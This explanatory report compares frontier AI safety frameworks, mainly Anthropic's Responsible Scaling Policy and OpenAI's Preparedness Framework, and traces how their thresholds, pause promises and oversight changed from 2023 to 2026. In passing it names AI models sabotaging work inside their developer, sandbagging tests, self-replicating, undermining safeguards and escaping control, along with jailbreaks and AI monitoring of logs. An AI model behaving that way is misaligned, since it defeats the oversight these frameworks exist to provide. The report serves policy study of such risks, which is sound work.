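# Have frontier AI safety frameworks become stricter? The evidence and how to measure it

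## What safety frameworks are and what it means for one to become stricter

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out how it will look for severe dangers in those models and what it will do if it finds them. These dangers include help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on critical computer systems, and AI that speeds up AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The documents began as voluntary policies. The European Union and California now attach legal duties to them, but the companies still write them and can rewrite them. It is hard to say whether the promises have become stricter or looser since 2023, because a single revision can both add a new danger to the list and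 drop a promise to stop.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks centre on a promise that if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, the developer will take stated steps before going any further. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. The December edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks then public and lists nine elements, which can be grouped into five parts.

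A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stated safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. Nine of the twelve frameworks have thresholds.

Developers use evaluations to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. Nine frameworks give some timetable for these evaluations. Only seven include an intention to draw out everything the model can do, which matters because a model that refuses a question in an ordinary chat may still be able to answer it.

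Safeguards lower the risk from the model. Some protect its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include safeguards of this type. All twelve include safeguards that restrict use, such as filters on the model's answers or checks on who gets access.

The promise to pause development or withhold a model applies when the safeguards are not good enough. Nine frameworks include conditions for withholding a model and eight include conditions for halting development, so a third of the developers have published no promise to stop developing a model.

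Governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and how the framework can be changed. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer with defined duties, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to the company's leadership, according to *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies. In July 2026 the institute still could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives (*AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, 2026).

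### From a test result to a decision

Suppose that an invented developer, Alder, has this commitment in its framework:

> Before Alder deploys any frontier model, inside or outside the company, an independent laboratory will test how much the model helps novices plan how to make a known biological weapon. If novices with the model score at least twice as high as novices with a search engine, Alder will not deploy the model until the laboratory has repeated the trial with safeguards on and the model group has scored below 1.25 times the search-engine group's score. Alder will publish the laboratory's results within thirty days.

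Alder trains a new model and sends it to the laboratory. The laboratory works with a version that does not refuse dangerous questions, so that refusals cannot mask its ability, and sets two groups of novices a thirty-point planning exercise. The group with a search engine averages 6 points and the group with the model averages 13. The ratio is about 2.2, above the threshold of 2, and Alder may not put the model into use. (A fuller framework would also oblige Alder to guard the weights more closely from this moment, since a thief could run the model without any filter.)

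Alder's engineers then train the model to refuse such requests and add a filter to its answers. The laboratory repeats the trial, now allowing the novices to try to get around the safeguards. They average 9 points, or 1.5 times the search-engine group's score, which is still too high. The engineers tighten the filter, the novices in the next trial average 7 points, a ratio of 1.17, and the responsible executive signs the release. Alder publishes the results of all three trials within thirty days. If no safeguard had lowered the score enough, Alder would not have released the model.

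The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the same sequence in its members' frameworks. An "enabling capability threshold" (Alder's factor of 2) triggers the extra scrutiny, and an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" (Alder's 1.25) determines whether the safeguarded model may go ahead. Few real commitments are as exact as Alder's. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they leave it flexibility. According to METR, xAI and Magic are exceptions that rely heavily on benchmark scores. When the wording is qualitative, the outcome depends heavily on who makes the judgement, so a framework's strictness depends partly on its governance.

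### The Seoul commitments and the twelve developers

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the United Kingdom and South Korea opened the AI Seoul Summit. At the summit, sixteen companies agreed to a common pledge, which the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) described as a world first.

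*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, is a voluntary pledge. Signatories agree to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they will stay below them, assign responsibility inside the company, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. They may change their approach later, but promise to explain why publicly. On 7 February 2025, MLex (2025) reported that NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined.

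Twelve of these twenty signatories have published a framework. The dates and version counts below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study that gathered the public versions of all twelve frameworks.

| Developer | Framework, at first publication | Earliest version | Labelled versions by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 9 |
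| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 4 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 | 2 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2 July 2024 | 1 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | 2 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | 1 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | 2 |
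| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 9 February 2025 | 1 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | 10 February 2025 | 5 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 11 February 2025 | 1 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 17 February 2025 | 1 |

Seven of the twelve developers published their frameworks within about two weeks of each other, around the Paris deadline. So for most developers, a trend "since 2023" can only start in early 2025.

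Eight signatories are missing from the table. In December 2025 METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six of them as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are borderline. According to METR, IBM has summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhu counted the same twelve developers in September 2026, so the list of missing signatories appears to be unchanged. Mistral AI and IBM could each have an unpublished framework, because the European Commission lists both as signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to have a safety framework for the most capable models and to send updates to a regulator.

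### Six ways to change a commitment

A framework's stringency is how much its text demands of the developer. This depends on what the text covers, when it takes effect, how firmly it binds the developer and what consequences follow. Zhu compares two versions one commitment at a time and treats a change as material if it alters any of six elements, all of which are present in Alder's commitment.

| What changes | Alder's wording | A looser edit | A tighter edit |
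|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any frontier model, in use inside or outside the company | Only models on public release | Also modified versions of models already in use |
| Trigger | Twice the search-engine score | "Significantly higher", with no number | One and a half times the search-engine score |
| Actor | An independent laboratory runs the trial | Alder's own staff run it | The laboratory and a government institute both run it |
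| Strength of obligation | "Will not put into use" | "Aims not to put into use" | None available |
| Disclosure | Results public within thirty days | A summary to regulators on request | Results and methods public before release |
| Consequence | No use until the safeguarded model passes | Use with extra monitoring while work continues | Training stops as well |

The row on strength of obligation has no tighter edit because Alder is already at the top of Zhu's four-level scale. The top level includes "must", "will", "commit to" and plain statements of present practice. The second level includes "intend", "aim" and "expect", the third "may", "could" and "consider", and the lowest "recommend" and "encourage".

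Alder's trigger is looser, even though "significantly higher" could be read as less than double, because nobody outside the company can now show that the model crossed it. Under the Seoul text, however, it should be possible to assess whether a developer has breached its thresholds.

Real edits are seldom as clear as these. In its February 2026 version, Microsoft reduced its scheduled discussions of how to improve the framework from every six months to at least every twelve, a minor but clear loosening. Naver's change is harder to classify. Its 2024 framework had a goal of evaluating systems every quarter, and sooner if performance had risen sixfold. The 2026 version has neither, and relies on an assessment before launch and evaluations after it. Zhu counts this as a weakening, but someone who thinks testing matters most just before launch could reasonably disagree. Zhu also counts a commitment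 as weakened, with a flag, if it became stricter in one way and looser in another. The opposite convention would give a different total.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A relative-risk clause lets a developer's safeguards or pauses depend on what its competitors have done. Alder's might read: "If another developer has released a model past this threshold without comparable safeguards, Alder may relax its own." Suppose a rival does this on the day the laboratory reports the ratio of 1.5. Alder may then release its model, which it would have to withhold without the clause.

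The Frontier Model Forum found provisions of this type, with conditions attached, in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, both undertook to remain more protective than the competitor in question. In favor of flexibility, the Forum argues that a fixed standard could handicap a developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that a company may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide rules. But it also warns of "risk creep", in which many releases each add a little risk that becomes large in total, and of a careless company shifting the baseline for everyone else. It does not settle the question. The Seoul promise not to deploy has no exception for what competitors do. A signatory could point out that the same text lets thresholds reflect "other relevant risk factors", but that would be a broad reading of a general phrase.

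A moving baseline can have a similar effect without such a clause. If Alder compared its model with whatever the public can already use, and a rival's public model brought novices to 11 points, Alder's 13 would be only 1.18 times the baseline, too low to reach the threshold. Microsoft measures the help a model gives beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). Meta looks for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not already make possible. When the Forum wrote, Anthropic fixed its baseline for initial risk assessments at 2023. Under a moving baseline, a framework can become looser in practice without any change to its wording, so comparing versions will not reveal the change.

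A promise with a relative-risk clause is looser, as written, than the same promise without one. A developer may argue that it would keep the conditional promise but would have broken the absolute one. That may be true, but it is a prediction about behaviour, which we can't test by reading the document.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

How strict a framework is, whether it has become stricter, and whether the company follows it are separate questions, and the answers can differ. If Alder softens "will" to "aims to" while a rival goes from no biological threshold to a vague one, the rival has become stricter, but Alder may still have the stricter framework. Outside assessors mostly score how strict a framework is, one version at a time, and their assessment can change when the text has not. Between the March and December 2025 editions of METR's *Common Elements*, the count of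 frameworks with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight. The added framework was NVIDIA's. Zhu's corpus contains only one NVIDIA framework, dated February 2025, so METR evidently read the same document differently in December.

A single framework can also become stricter in some respects and weaker in others. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding coverage of manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and models in internal use, and in the same entry asks the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". Whether the framework is stricter overall depends on how much weight is given to wider scope relative to weaker pause commitments, and neither the Seoul text nor the frameworks provide a way to weigh them.

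A company's conduct is even less closely tied to its framework's wording. Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), point out that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse, and that some loosened commitments may have been badly calibrated in the first place. There is also less evidence about what companies do than about what they write. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records signing, publishing and implementing as separate steps. It lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers, and calls the extent of implementation unclear for Google DeepMind and Meta.

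Only seven of the twelve developers have issued a second labelled version of their framework, so an assessor can look for change only in those seven. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have not, so an assessor can ask only how strict their frameworks are and whether the companies follow them.

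## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest and most often revised frontier AI safety framework, so it provides the longest record of how such promises change. The table below draws on Anthropic's version page and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
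|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with a promise to pause if safety procedures lag |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer evaluation interval, fewer prescribed methods, new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
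| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold redefined; freedom to pause stated outright |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Stronger role for an oversight trust in external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff see unredacted reports; redactions must be disclosed |

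Five of the nine versions took effect within a span of less than five months in 2026. Version 3.4 was apparently still current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) found nothing on the policy page newer than an August report.

The early versions centred on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Since version 2.0, an ASL has referred only to a set of safeguards. Until the 2026 rewrite, separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed.

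### The pause promise

In version 1.0 (2023), Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet follow the safety procedures for them. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summarised the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

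If Anthropic had a model that needed stronger safeguards, and those were three months from ready, version 1.0 would require the company to hold the model back and stop training more capable ones.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the company another option. Under the section "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were quicker to put in place, provided they gave the same level of assurance as the full standard. For example, Anthropic might block the model's answers in the dangerous field or keep its weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, the company had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. On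 paper this is no less protective than the original policy, because the required level of assurance is the same. In practice it could be looser, because the two executives would be judging the interim measures with a finished product waiting and might be too easily satisfied.

The exception for competitors also widened. A footnote in the version 2 texts allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic now says its earlier policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did, which somewhat overstates how firm the old promise was.

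In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the commitments to delay are in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In the wording of version 3.4, they apply in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
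- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall standard, and delay until it can.

In the example, suppose that a rival is two months behind and careless. Anthropic has no significant lead and its competitors are not all safe, so neither commitment applies and it may go ahead. This will probably be the usual case. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the leading US companies as often only a few months apart. The policy does not define a significant lead. It also puts the burden of proof on the case for delay, because neither commitment applies when the evidence about competitors is unclear.

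Anthropic may still pause when the policy doesn't require it, which it made explicit in version 3.1. In version 3.4, it writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This wording expresses an attitude toward pausing but leaves it optional, and "consider" ranks low on Zhu's scale of obligation.

### What counts as a highly capable model

The commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, but could not do the work of Anthropic's researchers, would not trigger either commitment. For weapons risks, Anthropic instead commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 measures, whatever its competitors do.

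Meeting either of two conditions crosses the research threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities improve at double the previous rate, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which gives a ninefold gain. Two years of such progress in one year would give an 81-fold gain.

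Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. Its version page described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance, but the policy's own changelog mentions "some substantive changes". The July revision addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to its old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress relative to what would have happened, but Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed, because the pace must also be double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Anthropic's stated aim is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not evidence of that. The reasoning is sound, but it means AI could account for half the pace of progress without triggering any commitment.

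Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met this threshold. The newsletter credits a bot as co-author, so it should be read with caution, but it quotes the filing directly. Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had written that it did not consider the threshold met for its newest released model. Since the appendix also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", the determination might trigger the first commitment if the company also has clear evidence that nobody else is close. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a few days before to publish an account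 of where the company stands against its policy.

### The fourfold compute trigger

Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power and twice the efficiency of the last one would need testing.

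In version 2.0 Anthropic kept the factor of four but changed the interval to six months' worth of improvements made after the main training run. It also dropped the requirements to use 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities and to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its warning tests and the dangerous level. Its reasons were that a three-month cycle favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and that the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer.

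Anthropic made these changes after a year's experience with the policy, and it published an unusually frank account of that year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had changed its tests of autonomous ability without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It changed the policy's text so that the same conduct would comply in future in three of the cases, and it responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps more systematically.

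Anthropic may have learned which of its rules were pointless, or it may have adjusted the rules to fit its conduct. The three-day delay supports the first explanation, because three days make no difference to safety. Dropping the buffer is more troubling, because Anthropic said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later, when abilities may improve less smoothly, but did not commit to bringing the requirement back.

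Version 3.4 has no compute trigger. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, plus a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. Anthropic decides what counts as significant. The change makes less difference to outsiders, who had no way to measure Anthropic's effective compute but can check when a report was published. It matters more to an employee or auditor inside the company, who could have checked whether effective compute had grown fourfold but can't check whether a model is "significantly" more capable.

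### Security against insiders

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing model weights. Until 14 May 2025, it excluded only one group of insiders, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee who decided to steal the weights for money. Anthropic activated the standard later that month.

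Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote, but gave substantive reasons for it. Its main fear about weapons was that many people would get access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the total risk. At the threshold for automated research, the danger was that the AI itself would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

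The first reason is plausible for a model that helps novices, since a thief would have to spread the weights widely to create the danger Anthropic had in mind. It is weaker if the thief is a state that wants the model for its own weapons programme, although Anthropic had a separate, higher threshold for that. Whether or not the reasons are good, the amendment clearly loosened the text by narrowing the standard's scope.

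The third version of the policy, which now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, addresses insiders again in both. Once models reach the automated research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also recommends that the whole industry prevent even the most privileged employees, including the chief executive, from misusing a model to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation is much stricter than anything in the 2025 standard, but Anthropic has not committed to following it.

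### What version 3.0 added

Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The main structural change is a table with one column for Anthropic's own plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the second column it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For novel chemical and biological weapons, for instance, the company plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses and to advise policymakers on early detection. The industry column calls for safeguards that would defeat even well-funded attackers, which probably means the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. The gap between the two columns shows how far Anthropic's plans fall short of what it believes safety requires. Few companies publish anything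 comparable. (It deals with legal duties separately, in a Frontier Compliance Framework.)

A second addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as "public goals", not hard commitments. It may change them, though it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. The goal is easier to assess than many of the old commitments because it was specific and had a date,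 but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

Risk Reports are the most demanding of the additions. They must cover all publicly deployed models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must state the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that it is "very unlikely" that they have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Readers can dispute these specific claims in ways they could not dispute a bare statement that a model is safe.

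If the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous plays a major role in a decision to proceed, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is not enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to appoint directors, must also approve the report. If Anthropic also judges the industry's absolute level of risk to be high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation.

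External review is required only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has redactions so important that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, but since April the trust has been able to request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must receive every section of the report with almost nothing removed. They may publish anything except confidential information.

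An early review suggests that this can work. In its August report, Anthropic estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed that part of the report with access to the full text, thought the public version understated the speedup. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, so the margin was narrower than a public reader could have known. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

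Later versions tightened some of these provisions and loosened others. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic committed to disclose the existence of each redaction, but it also reduced guaranteed access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

### The dispute over pausing alone

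Anthropic defends the conditional pause as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others continued without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would become less able to do useful safety research and to influence the rest. The world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

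In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also argued that the industry should slow down.

Critics answer that Anthropic treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed when its own behaviour affects it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing for the lead in order to set a good example, Anthropic induces others to race too. Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that a company can still set an example from behind, though less powerfully. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, warned in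 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies might use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Together these points make a serious objection, because if every developer promises to be careful only when the others are, none is obliged to be careful, and the promises lapse under the competitive pressure that made them worth having.

Anthropic and its critics disagree about how a pause by one developer would affect the risk from the others. Suppose three developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe. If one pauses, it removes one percentage point of risk. The pause increases total risk only if the other two add more than one point between them because they have lost the first developer's research and example. If they instead slow down because the leader has stopped pushing them, their risk falls too. Anthropic gives no estimate of either effect in the policy, and its critics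 have none either.

How much a pause by Anthropic would reduce risk also depends on the kind of danger. If a rival already sells an unprotected model that can help make a weapon, an attacker can use that one, so a pause by Anthropic removes much less than Anthropic's full share of the risk. Anthropic's argument is strongest in this case. It is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each such model adds a new danger whatever else is on the market. Yet Anthropic kept its unconditional commitment for weapons and made delay conditional at the automated research threshold, where loss of control is a central concern. Feasibility may explain this choice better than the argument does, because Anthropic already has its ASL-3 protections but may not be able to reach the security it recommends for automated research in any reasonable time.

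The industry's history partly supports each side. Most published frameworks now include some condition for halting development, which suggests that Anthropic's example in 2023 had an effect. But OpenAI and Google also wrote relative-risk clauses into theirs, and OpenAI did so ten months before version 3.0, so a firm promise from Anthropic evidently did not hold its rivals to the same standard. More recently, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like that of employees, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Mowshowitz praises both but adds that neither has given evaluators all the access it promised. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a rival would match a pause.

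Overall, GovAI thought that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, and that the update's value depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how others react. That is a reasonable defence of dropping an open-ended promise, but it does not explain why the replacement had to depend entirely on competitors. Anthropic could have promised a delay of limited length in all circumstances. A short delay would give up little of the research and influence that Anthropic fears losing. Mathur reports that in November 2026 the company postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and described six weeks as substantial given how close the leading companies are.

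He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. If AI needs six more generations to reach the most dangerous levels, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods would add up to only twelve weeks. More than 1,000 people have signed a statement criticising the risks the company is taking, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement. They object to much more than the wording of a policy, and a promise of six weeks would not satisfy them. But Anthropic has shown that it could keep such a promise, and version 3.4 does not contain one.

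## How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, compared with Anthropic's nine versions of its own framework, so nearly all the change came in one step. OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023. In an update for the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was working on a revision, and it published version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April. OpenAI announced a further rewrite in August 2026 but had apparently not published it by early December.

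| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for deployment | Risk is Medium or lower with safeguards on | For a model at High, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
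| Condition for further development | Risk is High or lower with safeguards on | For a model at Critical, safeguards meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI had yet to write |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before any deployment that might plausibly cross a threshold, and at some points in development |
| Final decision | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule |
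| Outside checks | Independent audits; access for researchers and governments | Third-party tests if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants them |

### Dangers and thresholds

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three categories of risk, which OpenAI calls "Tracked Categories", met all five criteria.

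Five other dangers became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting a level at which it must hold a model back. They are nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests). Sandbagging was a new concern, but some of the others had been under stricter rules in the Beta. The Beta rated a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction as Critical, which meant OpenAI could not develop it further without strong enough safeguards. OpenAI said it moved self-replication to the research list because it did not yet understand in enough detail how such a model would cause harm. It also argued that it could not fully study the danger from nuclear weapons without classified information.

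The remaining thresholds became looser in some ways and stricter in others. In biology and chemistry, High no longer covers a model that helps an expert create a new but fairly weak threat, and Critical no longer covers one that lets anyone create a known threat. But version 2 introduced the fixed 2021 baseline for measuring help to novices, which does not rise when rivals release newer models.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity became easier to reach, and therefore stricter. In the Beta, a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company named Astra as its first model at this level, because with the right tools it could exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Under the Beta's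 wording, that finding alone would not have been enough. (Both versions have an alternative test, which is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general goal, and Astra might have met that.)

OpenAI raised its Critical threshold for AI research. The Beta rated any model Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, and gave the example of finding and confirming a twofold gain in computing efficiency. For a Critical rating, version 2 requires either a superhuman research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. An AI that did all of OpenAI's research unaided, but only as well and as fast as its staff did in 2024, would arguably be Critical under the Beta but not under version 2. Anthropic's comparable threshold requires only a doubling of the pace.

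### What High and Critical require

Under the Beta, OpenAI would test each model with and without its safeguards. If a model rated High in biology without them was still High with them, OpenAI could not deploy it. Alder's rule in the earlier example works the same way.

OpenAI dropped the second test in Version 2, calling it a "flawed approach" in the change log. Its staff instead write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. This is probably the better method, because a test of the model would miss safeguards that operate outside it, such as identity checks and account bans. But the old test gave a result on the same scale as the threshold, with Medium as the pass mark, and nothing so definite replaced it. AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*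 calls the new version "clearly better but underspecified", and likewise argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance.

The consequences of reaching High also now depend on the danger. In the Beta, a High rating in any category blocked deployment until safeguards brought the risk down. In version 2, the safeguards listed for High are as follows:

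- For biology and chemistry, OpenAI must secure the model and protect it against misuse before external deployment.
- For cybersecurity, it must do both, and must also guard against misalignment before using the model on a large scale inside the company.
- For AI self-improvement, it must only secure the model.

The misalignment requirement is one of the main additions. The Beta's only similar provision applied at the Critical level, where OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that a model would not start dangerous tasks without being told to. AI Lab Watch considers the new treatment of internal use "much better" but finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. The requirement also oddly covers cybersecurity but not self-improvement, even though a misaligned model that does AI research could sabotage its successors.

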